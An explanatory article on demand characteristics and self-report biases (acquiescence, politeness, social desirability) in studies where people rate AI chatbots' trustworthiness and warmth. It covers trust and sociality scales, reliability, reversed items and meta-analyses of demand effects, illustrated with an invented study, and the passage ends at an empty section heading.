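# Demand characteristics and self-report bias when people rate AI chatbots

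## What chatbot ratings are used for and how bias enters them

A chatbot rating is a number that a person gives a conversational program after using it, usually by marking agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers collect these ratings because they cannot tell from a chat log alone how far the user trusted the program or saw it as a social being. Questionnaires measure the second impression, called perceived sociality, through ratings of warmth, social presence (the sense that someone is there) or human likeness. The method is cheap and quick, but psychologists and survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers about their own impressions depend partly on who asks and how.

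In the typical study, a researcher builds versions of a chatbot that express different amounts of empathy, randomly assigns people to one version, and then gives them a questionnaire. Seitz, in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (2024), asked 355 people to imagine having chest pain that spread to the arms and to consult a health chatbot. All four versions followed the same script, but one added sentences such as "I can well understand your concerns", one added expressions of sympathy, one added offers of help, and the control version added nothing. Participants then answered three questions about warmth and six about willingness to trust. Other studies show each person several versions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), each participant had 18 exchanges with a chatbot and, after every second one, rated trust, warmth, human-likeness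 and six other impressions on 7-point scales. Rating formats also vary. *Watching AI Think* (2026) used a slider from 0 to 100 for "I trusted the chatbot" and a 7-point scale for "The chatbot was warm".

In an invented study, 200 people talk with a chatbot about their sleep, half with an empathetic version and half with a neutral one, and then rate their trust in it on a 7-point scale. The mean rating is 5.2 for the empathetic version and 4.7 for the neutral one. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are around their mean, is 1.25 in both groups. Dividing the 0.5-point gap by 1.25 gives a standardised difference, or d, of 0.40. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who used the empathetic version would be more trusting about 61 times in 100. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from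 about 0.15 to 0.85 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

A researcher with this result would probably report that empathy raises trust, and other people would build on that finding. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* that many interactive systems are already designed with empathy as a core principle. Developers also use ratings more directly, either to choose between two candidate versions or to train a model on human judgements of its answers, which makes whatever pleases the judges more common. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have ranked models by the votes of users who see two anonymous answers side by side and pick one. Like a 7-point rating, each vote is a person's report of an impression.

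### From question to answer

In *Measurement*, a review of the psychology of self-report, Schwarz argues that people can rarely retrieve a finished opinion and have to form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. This seems especially likely for someone who is rating a chatbot they met a few minutes ago and has never had to think about whether to trust it.

The standard account of how people form an answer goes back to the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau, who described four steps in 1984. *A hybrid response process model for business surveys* lists them as comprehension, retrieval, judgement and communication. In *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (2003), Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues used a slightly finer version of the same scheme to work out where each bias has the most effect.

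A participant rating the statement "I trusted the chatbot" first has to decide what it means. Trust could refer to the accuracy of the advice, the safety of personal data or the good intentions behind the product. Podsakoff and colleagues expect this kind of ambiguity to be the biggest problem at the comprehension step. People often interpret a vague question using the questions around it, so if "The chatbot was warm" comes just before, they may take trust to mean something close to warmth.

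Then the participant recalls all or part of the conversation. Mood, setting and earlier questions influence which parts they remember. A block of questions about empathy, for example, would bring the chatbot's kind sentences to mind and give them more weight in the answer. Earlier questions can affect all four steps, according to *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement*.

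At the judgement step, the participant forms an opinion from these recollections and fills in what is missing. Participants do this partly with everyday theories, such as that kind people are usually trustworthy, so a chatbot that seems kind probably is too. They also use demand characteristics, which are cues in a study from which participants infer what the researcher expects. The psychologist Martin Orne made the term standard in the 1960s. The cues can come from the recruitment notice, the instructions, the wording of an item or the chatbot's behaviour. A participant who is unsure may rely on such a cue without wanting to please the researcher.

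Communication covers both picking a number and editing it, and most of the familiar biases belong to the editing:

- A participant who privately arrives at 4 may mark 5 because the researcher seems to hope for it. The change in responses that demand characteristics cause is a demand effect. Its usual size is a separate question, and Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, detected none on average among more than 12,000 people.
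- Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good by prevailing norms. Mummolo and Peterson keep it apart from demand effects because the respectable answer may or may not be the one the researcher wants. A man embarrassed at having found comfort in software might rate its warmth low in a study whose author hopes for a high number.
- Interviewer-based bias, or politeness bias, makes answers kinder when the one who asks is also the one under judgement, as when a chatbot closes the conversation by asking the user to rate it. A close relative is leniency, the habit of crediting people one knows and likes with more good traits than people one dislikes.
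- Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. A participant with no real view on trust marks "agree", and does the same for warmth and human likeness.

Demand characteristics affect ratings both when participants form a view and when they report it. A promise of anonymity gives people less reason to edit their answers, but it does little if the cue has already changed their judgement, because they sincerely believe the rating they give. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) concluded that the step model still generates useful research but neglects motivational and social sources of error. This omission is serious for chatbot ratings, since politeness and the wish to please are both social.

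### Reliability and validity

Some error in a rating is random, as when a participant misreads a word or hesitates between 4 and 5 and picks one. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Validity is how well a score reflects what it is meant to measure. A scale can be quite reliable but much less valid, because a consistent bias looks the same in the scores as a stable attitude.

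In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023) average seven large reanalyses of older questionnaire data. They attribute 41% of the variation in scores to what the researchers wanted to measure, 24% to the method of measurement and 33% to random error. A researcher who looked only at reliability would see roughly 65% and feel fairly safe, although more than a third of that comes from the method. The data are from fields such as marketing, education and manufacturing, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for chatbot ratings. The review also reports that some scholars think the problem of method bias is exaggerated, and that a few have called it an urban legend.

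Trust is an attitude, and in one of the older datasets method accounted for about 41% of the variation in attitude measures, which was more than average. Podsakoff and colleagues calculated that, because of this effect, two unrelated attitudes would still show a correlation of about 0.23 when people report both through typical questionnaires. So when warmth and trust rise together on the same form, a modest part of the link may come from the form. This affects any study which argues that empathy works through warmth, as Seitz does.

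All these percentages concern why scores differ between people. A bias that raised every rating by half a point would shift the means without adding to the variation, so no reliability statistic would reveal it.

### Shared and differential bias

For a comparison between two versions, the question is how much bias each group's mean contains. The observed difference has two parts:

*observed difference = difference in experience + difference in reporting bias*

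The last term is the bias in the empathetic group minus the bias in the neutral group. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) derived this decomposition for demand effects in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, and they note that their framework adapts easily to other inferences that participants make. They start from the "natural" action, the one a person would take with no motive to please the experimenter. Similarly, "experience" in the formula means the answer a person would have given without the cue, the audience or the urge to agree. This definition still applies if people form their answers on the spot, when there may be no true trust score to recover.

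Applied to the sleep study, with its reported means of 5.2 and 4.7, the decomposition gives the following:

| Assumed upward bias | Empathetic, without bias | Neutral, without bias | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 in both groups | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 in the empathetic group only | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 empathetic, 0.5 neutral | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

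A bias of equal size in all conditions cancels out when ratings in one condition are subtracted from ratings in another. If everyone adds half a point out of courtesy, the conclusion that people trust the empathetic version of a chatbot more still holds.

Courtesy does affect claims about the level of trust. Suppose the researcher writes that users trust the chatbot because both means lie above the scale's midpoint of 4. Without the half point that courtesy adds, the neutral version's mean is 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.95 to 4.45, so it is no longer clearly above the midpoint. The empathetic version's mean is 4.7, which is still above the midpoint, but by 0.7 points instead of 1.2. Since nobody knows in advance whether courtesy adds 0.2 points or 1.2, a mean above the midpoint is weak evidence of trust in either version.

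The bias also cancels only if participants have room on the scale to raise their ratings. A participant whose honest rating is already 7 on a 7-point scale cannot go higher out of politeness. If more people in the empathetic group are near the top, politeness raises that group's mean by less than the other group's, which shrinks the measured difference even when both groups are equally inclined to be polite.

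Differential bias is larger in one condition than in another, so it can be mistaken for a real effect. Even a small bias can account for much of an observed difference. In the third row of the table, bias adds 0.3 points to the ratings of people who met the empathetic version and nothing to the ratings of the others, which accounts for 60% of the observed 0.5-point gap. The remaining 0.2 points correspond to a d of 0.16. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, a study would need more than 600 people per version, compared with about 100 for the original d of 0.40. Differential bias can also hide a real difference, for instance if participants found the empathy manipulative and lowered their ratings in protest.

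Random assignment does not prevent this bias. It makes the two groups alike before they meet the chatbot, but the bias arises afterwards, from the thing the researcher varied. de Quidt and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which people decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger. In the example, everyone would naturally give $4. Participants who are told that the stranger knows about the choice infer that the experimenter wants generosity and give $5, while those who are told that the stranger does not know infer that the experimenter wants selfishness and give nothing. The experiment finds a $5 effect when the real effect is zero. An empathetic chatbot could act as a similar hint, since a participant who receives three sympathetic sentences in a row may well guess what the questions about warmth are for.

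A bias can also differ between groups when participants haven't guessed the hypothesis. Schwarz describes an American survey question on whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Asking a question about a serious birth defect first lowered support by 19.5 percentage points among younger respondents but did not lower it among those aged 65 and over. Older people therefore looked more conservative than younger people when the birth defect question came second, and no different when it came first. Schwarz concludes that a gap between age groups in self-reports may be a true difference, a difference in how people answer, or an unknown mixture of both. The same applies to groups who have just talked to different chatbots.

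Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not separate the two parts. With 10,000 participants, the confidence interval would be narrow around 0.5, but 0.5 is the sum of the parts, and a split of 0.5 and 0 would fit the data as well as 0.2 and 0.3. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Shared bias is a problem for a developer who releases a chatbot once its mean trust rating passes 5, because switching to more courteous raters could be enough to meet the target. Leaderboards built on side-by-side votes avoid most of that bias, because a voter's general generosity applies to both answers. But if voters favour the friendlier answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, that preference directly affects the ranking.

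## Choosing the questions about trust and sociality

A researcher who wants to measure trust in a chatbot can write new questions or use a published questionnaire. Writing new questions is the most common choice, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of how researchers study trust in automated systems. Many of these new measures are a single question, such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" A single question takes little time and is easy to repeat during a conversation, but other researchers can't easily compare their results with it, and if a participant misreads it, there are no other answers to offset the error. With a published questionnaire, the researcher averages the answers to several statements, called items, so misreading one has less effect on the result.

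### Trust scales

The most widely used published scale for trust in automation, introduced by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system has integrity", "The system is reliable", "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system". Someone could rate the familiarity statement 7 for a program they consider useless. A 4 on this scale is halfway between no trust and extreme trust, not a neutral point, so a mean of 4.7 doesn't show more trust than distrust.

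Jian and colleagues built their trust scale from words that people connect with trust. Expert reviewers for the Human-Robot Interaction Scale Database note in its *Trust in Automation* entry that the original study tested words, but the finished scale consists of statements. They could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements before publication.

Two validation studies fill much of that gap. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 Americans each read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were higher for the systems that performed well (d = 1.6 to 1.9). Another 270 people read about systems with more or less integrity, and the differences were similarly large (d = 1.5 to 2.5). In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people videos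 of a chatbot and an automated car. One chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the other said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5000. The seven trust items averaged 4.57 for the first chatbot and 2.00 for the second (d of about 2).

The scale can distinguish a working system from a broken one. The difference in the invented sleep study, a d of 0.40, is about a fifth as large, and both of its chatbots could be equally accurate. The 2025 results provide little evidence of how well the scale would distinguish a kind chatbot from a neutral one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also reports that trust scores predicted people's intentions to follow the system, but the same questionnaire measured those intentions, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the scores predict what users do.

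Studies disagree on whether the scale pushes ratings upward. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that it is skewed toward positive ratings. They also counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The aviation study *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* found no such skew among nearly 300 people who had used a weather-hazard aid, with group means ranging from 4.02 to 4.58. The failing chatbot's mean of 2.00 also doesn't suggest that the scale forces everyone toward the top.

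These later results make a large upward bias in every setting unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Scores can all be 0.3 points too high and still be symmetrically distributed, so a test for skewness would miss that error. Such a shared bias would matter mainly to people who want to measure how much users trust a single system.

Researchers also change the wording, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) replaces "the system" with "the automated decision aid" in all 12 items, and Scharowski and colleagues used "the AI". A later review by Gutzwiller and other colleagues, *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), warns that such changes can easily undermine a scale's validation. In *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), Merwin, Hammack and colleagues knew of the advice against changing items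 but replaced "system" with "arm" in a study of pointing hands, because participants had misread the original word. That seems reasonable, since a misunderstood word is worse than an untested one. In a chatbot study, "the system" could mean the chatbot, the survey website or the company behind both. "The chatbot" is clearer, provided that the researcher uses it in every condition, reports the change and checks that the items still correlate with one another.

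Newer scales divide trust differently. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 items on reliability, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions and trust itself. Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust, and lets participants skip items that do not apply to the machine. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, which introduces a scale for large language models, argues that older automation mostly calculated or retrieved information, whereas these models produce text that can simulate expertise and empathy. When a chatbot talks about sleep problems, kind wording would probably affect moral trust more than ratings of "The system provides security", an item from the 2000 scale.

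### Sociality scales

The Godspeed questionnaire, from *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (2009), consists of 24 pairs of opposite words, each rated on a five-point scale. Participants place a robot between "machinelike" and "humanlike", "unfriendly" and "friendly", or "unconscious" and "conscious". Some pairs, such as "moving rigidly" and "moving elegantly", don't apply to a text chatbot. The pair "artificial" and "lifelike" appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy, so those two scores correlate partly because they share a question.

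The Robotic Social Attributes Scale uses 18 single words, grouped into competence, warmth and discomfort. Its warmth words include "compassionate", "emotional" and "organic". Questions about social presence often come from research on shopping websites, where participants rated statements such as "There is a sense of human contact". The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, from 2024, has ten statements, including "The system sympathized with me" and "I trusted the system". Because the second of these is about trust, a researcher who uses this scale for empathy and another for trust will find some correlation between them. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer validated instrument for people's experiences with artificial social agents in general.

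The HRI Scale Database, hosted at George Mason University, helps with the choice. Its expert panel checks the paper behind each scale against 13 minimal steps of scale development, such as defining the concept and testing validity, and turns the result into a percentage. These are the HRI Scale Database ratings for some scales that a chatbot researcher might consider:

| Scale | Subject | Items | Rating |
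|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation (Jian) | trust and distrust | 12 | 46% |
| Trust in Automation (Körber) | trust and its sources | 19 | 62% |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | performance and moral trust | 16 | 62% |
| Godspeed | general impression of a robot | 24 | 23% |
| Robotic Social Attributes Scale | competence, warmth, discomfort | 18 | 85% |
| Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale | sociability, disturbance, agency, animacy | 16 | 92% |
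| Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism | human likeness | 20 | 92% |
| Perceived Empathy (RoPE) | a robot's empathy | 16 | 38% |

The percentages reflect the analyses reported for a scale more than the quality of its questions. According to the HRI Scale Database, a scale loses points when an analysis was not performed or not reported, and a low score does not mean that researchers should avoid the scale. The 2000 trust scale lost points for lacking a reliability figure, a test of its structure and a test of validity, all of which the 2025 studies have since supplied. Small differences between ratings deserve little weight, because the database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) entry ticks four of the 13 steps, which would make 31%, but gives the rating as 23%. The Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism is rated 92% and includes the item "The robot knows the meaning of life", so a high rating doesn't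 guarantee suitable questions either.

### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Researchers usually defend a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly the items correlate with one another. If all items have the same spread, the formula is:

*alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Suppose the trust score in the sleep study is the average of six items and r is 0.40. Alpha is then 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.80, which many researchers regard as good.

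The remaining 20% is random error. It widens the spread of scores without moving the group means, so it shrinks the standardised difference, an effect known as attenuation:

*observed d = true d × √reliability*

The square root of 0.80 is about 0.89, so a true d of 0.45 becomes an observed d of 0.40. In the sleep study, random error leaves the gap at 0.5 points but raises the standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.25.

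Measurement error shrinks the observed effect less when a scale has more items. The 12 items of the 2000 scale had an alpha of 0.94 in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which would leave the observed d at about 0.43. The sleep study would then need about 85 people per version instead of about 100 for the same chance of detecting the effect. Three items with the same average correlation as those 12 would have an alpha of roughly 0.80. The same paper includes a three-item short form, and by this estimate a researcher who used it would ask nine fewer questions but need about 15 more participants per version.

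Correcting for attenuation assumes the gap between the means is real. If bias produced 0.3 of the 0.5 points, dividing by 0.89 enlarges those 0.3 points as well as the other 0.2.

A high alpha shows only that the items are correlated, and a shared habit of answering can cause that correlation. If trust accounts for 30% of the variation in each of the six items, acquiescence for 10%, and noise specific to each item for 60%, then any two items correlate at 0.40 and alpha is 0.80, as before. Averaging the six answers cuts the noise variance to a sixth but leaves the variance from trust and acquiescence unchanged, so the score is 60% trust, 20% acquiescence and 20% noise. Going from six items to 12 raises alpha to 0.89, but also raises acquiescence's share of the score to 22%.

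Acquiescence is especially hard to separate out in trust research. Posten (2022), in *Who's a yea-sayer*, found that people who habitually trust others also tend to give more affirmative answers, and that this holds across different communication contexts. A high trust score from someone who agrees with everything may therefore reflect some real trust, and removing all the acquiescence from the score would remove part of that trust too. Random assignment should spread such people evenly across the two chatbots, so most of this bias should affect both groups equally. It could differ between the groups if the neutral chatbot left so little impression that its users fell back on agreeing, which would raise the neutral group's mean and hide part of a real difference.

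### Reversed items

The usual remedy for acquiescence is to word half the items so that agreement means distrust, then reverse their scores before averaging. A participant who agrees with everything then scores near the middle. In the six-item example, reversing three items raises trust's share of the score from 60% to 75%. Alpha falls from 0.80 to 0.70 because acquiescence no longer raises the average correlation between items, so choosing by alpha alone would favor the worse scale.

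Reversed items can also cause problems. Scharowski and colleagues warn that participants may overlook or misunderstand negative statements, and that the resulting patterns can make one attitude look like two. This might have affected their own main result. Jian and colleagues had found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and treated them as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.70, and a model with two separate factors fitted their data better. They recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, and argue that a person can reasonably have both, for instance by trusting a chatbot to write poems while distrusting its scientific references.

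Random error explains little of the gap between −0.70 and −1. The two scores had alphas of 0.94 and 0.88, and correcting for this unreliability moves the correlation only to about −0.77. Acquiescence could explain the rest, because it raises trust and distrust scores together and so weakens the negative correlation between them. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, acquiescence would need to account for only about 12% of the stable variation in each score to produce −0.77. That is plausible, and well below the share that Podsakoff and colleagues attributed to method.

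Scharowski and colleagues also point out that trust and distrust relate differently to emotion. Positive emotion correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotion correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. But acquiescence would push all four correlations upward, and in both pairs the positive correlation is larger in magnitude than the negative one. There may still be good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, but these data don't settle the question.

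Whether trust and distrust are scored separately or together affects how much the reversed items protect against acquiescence. If acquiescence adds half a point to every answer, the average of the seven trust items rises by half a point, but the combined 12-item score, with the five distrust items flipped, rises by only 0.08. A researcher can report both the separate scores and the combined one. If the empathetic chatbot raises trust and lowers distrust, acquiescence is an unlikely explanation. If it raises both, acquiescence is a serious possibility, although mixed feelings about the chatbot would produce the same pattern.

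### Items that repeat the manipulation

Participants can answer some questions by recalling the chatbot's text, because the questions closely match what the researcher varied. In *Watching AI Think*, one version of the chatbot spent five seconds displaying its "thinking", which included the aim of responding to the user's feelings with empathy. The suggestions that followed came from the same prompting in all conditions. Participants saw this version as warm, empathic and caring. They may have felt cared for, or they may have accurately reported what they had read. The item "The system sympathized with me" would raise the same doubt in Seitz's study, where one chatbot explicitly expressed sympathy.

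Averaging the items can hide the problem. Suppose two of the six items in the sleep study touch on kindness, and the empathetic group rates them 1.5 points higher than the neutral group does but rates the other four the same. The average rises by 0.5 points, which is the entire observed gap. A reader who saw only the average would think trust had risen on every item.

To find items that participants could answer from the script alone, the researcher can show the script and the items to someone who does not know the hypothesis and ask which answers follow from the script. Those items can be used to check that participants noticed the empathy, and the rest can be used in the main analysis. The 2000 trust scale suits the main analysis because none of its statements mentions kindness or feelings. If people rate a chatbot as more reliable after a few sympathetic sentences, they are doing more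 than repeating the script.

Removing items is a bigger problem for warmth. A warmth scale without its kindness items may no longer measure warmth, and its scores are no longer comparable with those from other studies. If the research question is whether kind wording makes a chatbot seem warm, some overlap between the wording and the items is unavoidable. The researcher can keep those items and limit the claim to how the wording came across.

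### Literal and "as if" readings

The HRI Scale Database's *Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism (SSRA)* (2025) entry includes the items "The robot has consciousness" and "The robot can express its emotions". A participant might be sure that a chatbot feels nothing but find that it talked like a sympathetic friend. This person would mark 1 for "It has feelings" if they took it literally, but might mark 6 if they took it to mean that the chatbot behaved as if it had feelings. A group average of 3.5 could come from people with mild beliefs about machine feelings or from an even mix of these two readings.

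The bias differs between groups if the chatbot's style affects how participants interpret the question. After a sympathetic conversation, the "as if" meaning may come to mind more easily, so the group that used the empathetic chatbot would score higher even if nobody's beliefs about the machine had changed.

Separate questions, such as "The chatbot came across as if it had feelings" and "I believe that the chatbot has feelings", can distinguish participants' impressions from their beliefs. Using both doubles the number of items and changes the published wording. Seeing them side by side may also lead participants to draw a distinction they hadn't made during the conversation. A simpler option is to ask about ten pilot participants to explain their answers aloud, which reveals misreadings but can't measure how common they are.

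### Standards that differ between conditions

People rate a chatbot's warmth or human likeness against some standard, and the chatbot may influence which standard they use. Someone who talked with a neutral version might compare it with other customer-service bots and give it a 5 for warmth. Someone who talked with an empathetic version might start thinking of it as a counsellor, compare it with human counsellors and also give it a 5. The ratings would then be the same even though the second person had the warmer conversation.

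Ratings collected by Merwin and colleagues may reflect this problem. Each of their 106 participants saw either a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a tripod gripper pointing at things. On the Godspeed anthropomorphism items, the human hand averaged only 3.11 out of 5, though one would expect it to score close to the maximum for human likeness. On the trust scale it scored 3.48, below the humanoid hand's 3.92. People who saw only a human hand may have judged it by stricter standards than people who saw a robot. They may also have been confused about how to rate a hand as conscious or unconscious and chosen the middle of the scale.

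Measurement invariance tests check whether the items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in both groups. They can detect when one item's meaning has changed, but they can miss a change in respondents' standards that shifts their answers to all the items together. They also need large samples. Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 responses per group for their factor analysis, several times the size of a typical chatbot experiment.

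A more direct check is to have everyone rate the same short transcript of a third chatbot after rating the chatbot they used. If the empathetic group rates the transcript 0.4 points lower than the neutral group does, the empathetic group's standard has probably risen by about that much, and the researcher can adjust the comparison to match. This adjustment assumes that people judge the transcript by the same standard as their own conversation. It also fails if the empathetic group rates the transcript lower only because it looks cold next to the chatbot they just used.

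Naming the standard of comparison in the question, as in "Compared with other chatbots I have used", takes less time but only works for people who have used others. Showing each participant both versions gives everyone the same standard, but it makes the purpose of the study much easier to guess.

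## What happens when participants guess the hypothesis

A participant who works out that a study is about empathy and trust may try to help the researcher, resist, or answer as they would have anyway. The worry that people mostly help goes back to Orne, who argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) that participants want to know what the experiment is for and have a stake in its success.

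Orne came to this view while looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse it unless hypnotised. His team gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each with 224 additions to do, took away the person's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. The team then added cards telling people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. People still tended to keep going for hours, and afterwards they described the work as an endurance test or something similar. When Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked why, while others who had first agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked where to do them.

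These groups had only three or four members each, and they showed obedience rather than bias, since tearing up paper on request doesn't push a result towards anyone's hypothesis. Orne linked obedience to bias by arguing that people who put up with this much must think research is worthwhile, so they will want the study they are in to work. They therefore look for the hypothesis in whatever cues they have and try to confirm it. Orne called such a person a "good subject" and noted how often participants finished by asking whether they had ruined the experiment.

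Orne and Karl Scheibe's study of sensory deprivation bears more directly on bias. They suspected that alarming preparations caused some of the effects that other researchers had attributed to the lack of sights and sounds. Everyone in their study spent four hours alone in a quiet, well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, while the ten people in the other group had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, although only six differences were significant at a lenient 10% threshold. In a chatbot study, a consent form warning that users may become emotionally attached could act as a similar cue.

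### Other ways to take part

In a 1972 review, the psychologists Stephen Weber and Thomas Cook described four roles that participants may adopt. The good subject tries to give the result the researcher wants. The faithful subject follows the instructions and ignores any suspicion about the hypothesis. The negativistic subject tries to spoil the result, and the apprehensive subject worries about how the answers will look. A participant whose honest trust rating is 5, and who suspects that the researcher hopes for a high number, might mark 6 as a good subject, 5 as a faithful one and 3 as a negativistic one. An apprehensive participant's answer depends on what a high rating seems to reveal about them.

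The "good subject", who tries to confirm the hypothesis, may not be the most common type of participant. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* cites a review of demand characteristics which concluded that participants typically care more about following instructions well than about supporting a particular hypothesis. People can also push back when a topic touches them personally. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which frequent players of violent video games downplayed their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to the games. Devoted users of companion chatbots might react the same way to a study that seems designed to show unhealthy attachment.

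Asking participants afterwards which role they played does not work well. Nichols and Maner's *The good-subject effect* (2008) found that people who knew the hypothesis tended to confirm it, and that this tendency depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. But according to Corneille and Lush's *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, none of the participants who had heard the hypothesis at the start admitted knowing it when interviewed. Orne had predicted this and called it a "pact of ignorance". A participant who admits to knowing too much may spoil the data, and the researcher would rather not lose a participant, so neither pursues the question. A chatbot study's report that no participants guessed its purpose is therefore weak evidence that they were unaware of it.

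### How large the effect is

To measure demand effects, researchers tell some participants the hypothesis, or strongly hint at it, and compare their answers with those of people who heard nothing. Coles and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 results of this kind from 52 studies. On average, answers shifted towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. (For samples of any size, g is nearly the same as d.)

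The effect varies widely around this average. The prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. Coles and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, which combine to about 0.33. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about a quarter are negative, meaning that knowing the hypothesis pushes answers away from it. A little over a quarter are larger than 0.40, the entire effect in the invented sleep study.

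Mummolo and Peterson got a different result from political survey experiments. In one of the five they repeated, participants decided whether the United States should use force against a country developing nuclear weapons, which some read was a democracy and others read was not. Mummolo and Peterson also randomly chose who would learn the hypothesis. They then asked whether the gap between the two versions was wider among people who knew it:

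*change in effect = gap among informed participants − gap among uninformed participants*

Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants the hypothesis did not, on average, change the difference between experimental groups. That difference is also a suitable measure for comparing chatbots, because bias shared by both sets of ratings cancels out. One objection is that uninformed participants may already have guessed the hypothesis and complied, in which case telling them would add nothing. To test this, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants to expect the effect and others to expect its opposite. Neither message moved the results in the stated direction.

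Woodley and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,252 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In one, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some were told that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would. Of this group, 57% later said the hypothesis was that people would send a large share, compared with 14% of those given no hint. Yet the two groups gave almost the same amount, 35 and 32 cents. In another experiment, participants imagined being a vet who infects animals for medical research and decided whether to quit. Of those told that they were expected to quit, 58% chose to, compared with 55% of those given no hint.

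The remaining experiment is the most similar to rating a chatbot, because participants rated warmth. They used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics, then watched a series of flashing images and rated their warmth again. Some had read that the images would increase warmth, others that they would decrease it. Each image appeared for only 16 milliseconds, so the images themselves were very unlikely to affect warmth. Average warmth changed by less than a fifth of a point in every group.

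If some people comply with a hypothesis and others rebel against it, their responses can cancel out and leave the mean unchanged. Woodley and colleagues checked for this by comparing the spread of changes in warmth between groups. The spread was greater among people who had read that the images would decrease warmth, but further analysis didn't reveal separate groups of compliers and rebels. A better reason for caution in applying this experiment to chatbots is that between 65% and 75% of participants in each group thought the images would have no effect on other people, whereas a kind chatbot could plausibly make people feel warmer. Participants had also just given a first rating and may have repeated it.

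Woodley and colleagues combined the three experiments and estimate the effect of a hint towards higher answers at d = 0.04. They consider an effect larger than 0.20 in either direction unlikely. The table applies these figures to the sleep study, where the gap in trust was 0.5 points and the standard deviation was 1.25, on the assumption that only users of the empathetic chatbot changed their answers.

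| Assumed demand effect | d | Points on the 7-point scale | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, Woodley and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Upper limit, Woodley and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average, Coles and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Top of prediction interval, Coles and colleagues | 0.89 | 1.11 | −0.61 |
| Bottom of prediction interval, Coles and colleagues | −0.46 | −0.58 | 1.08 |

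A typical demand effect would leave roughly half of the gap or more, though an extreme one could reverse or double it. So the sleep study's result would probably hold, but a researcher who found a d of 0.15 would have much less reason for confidence.

Mummolo and Peterson reached a similar view by studying participants who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment and then took part in another. The effect was about six percentage points larger among these participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if it was real and came entirely from compliance, it would inflate the average effect by only two or three points. When Mummolo and Peterson subtracted three points from 40 published treatment effects, two lost statistical significance and four changed sign, none of which had been significant before.

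### Why the results differ

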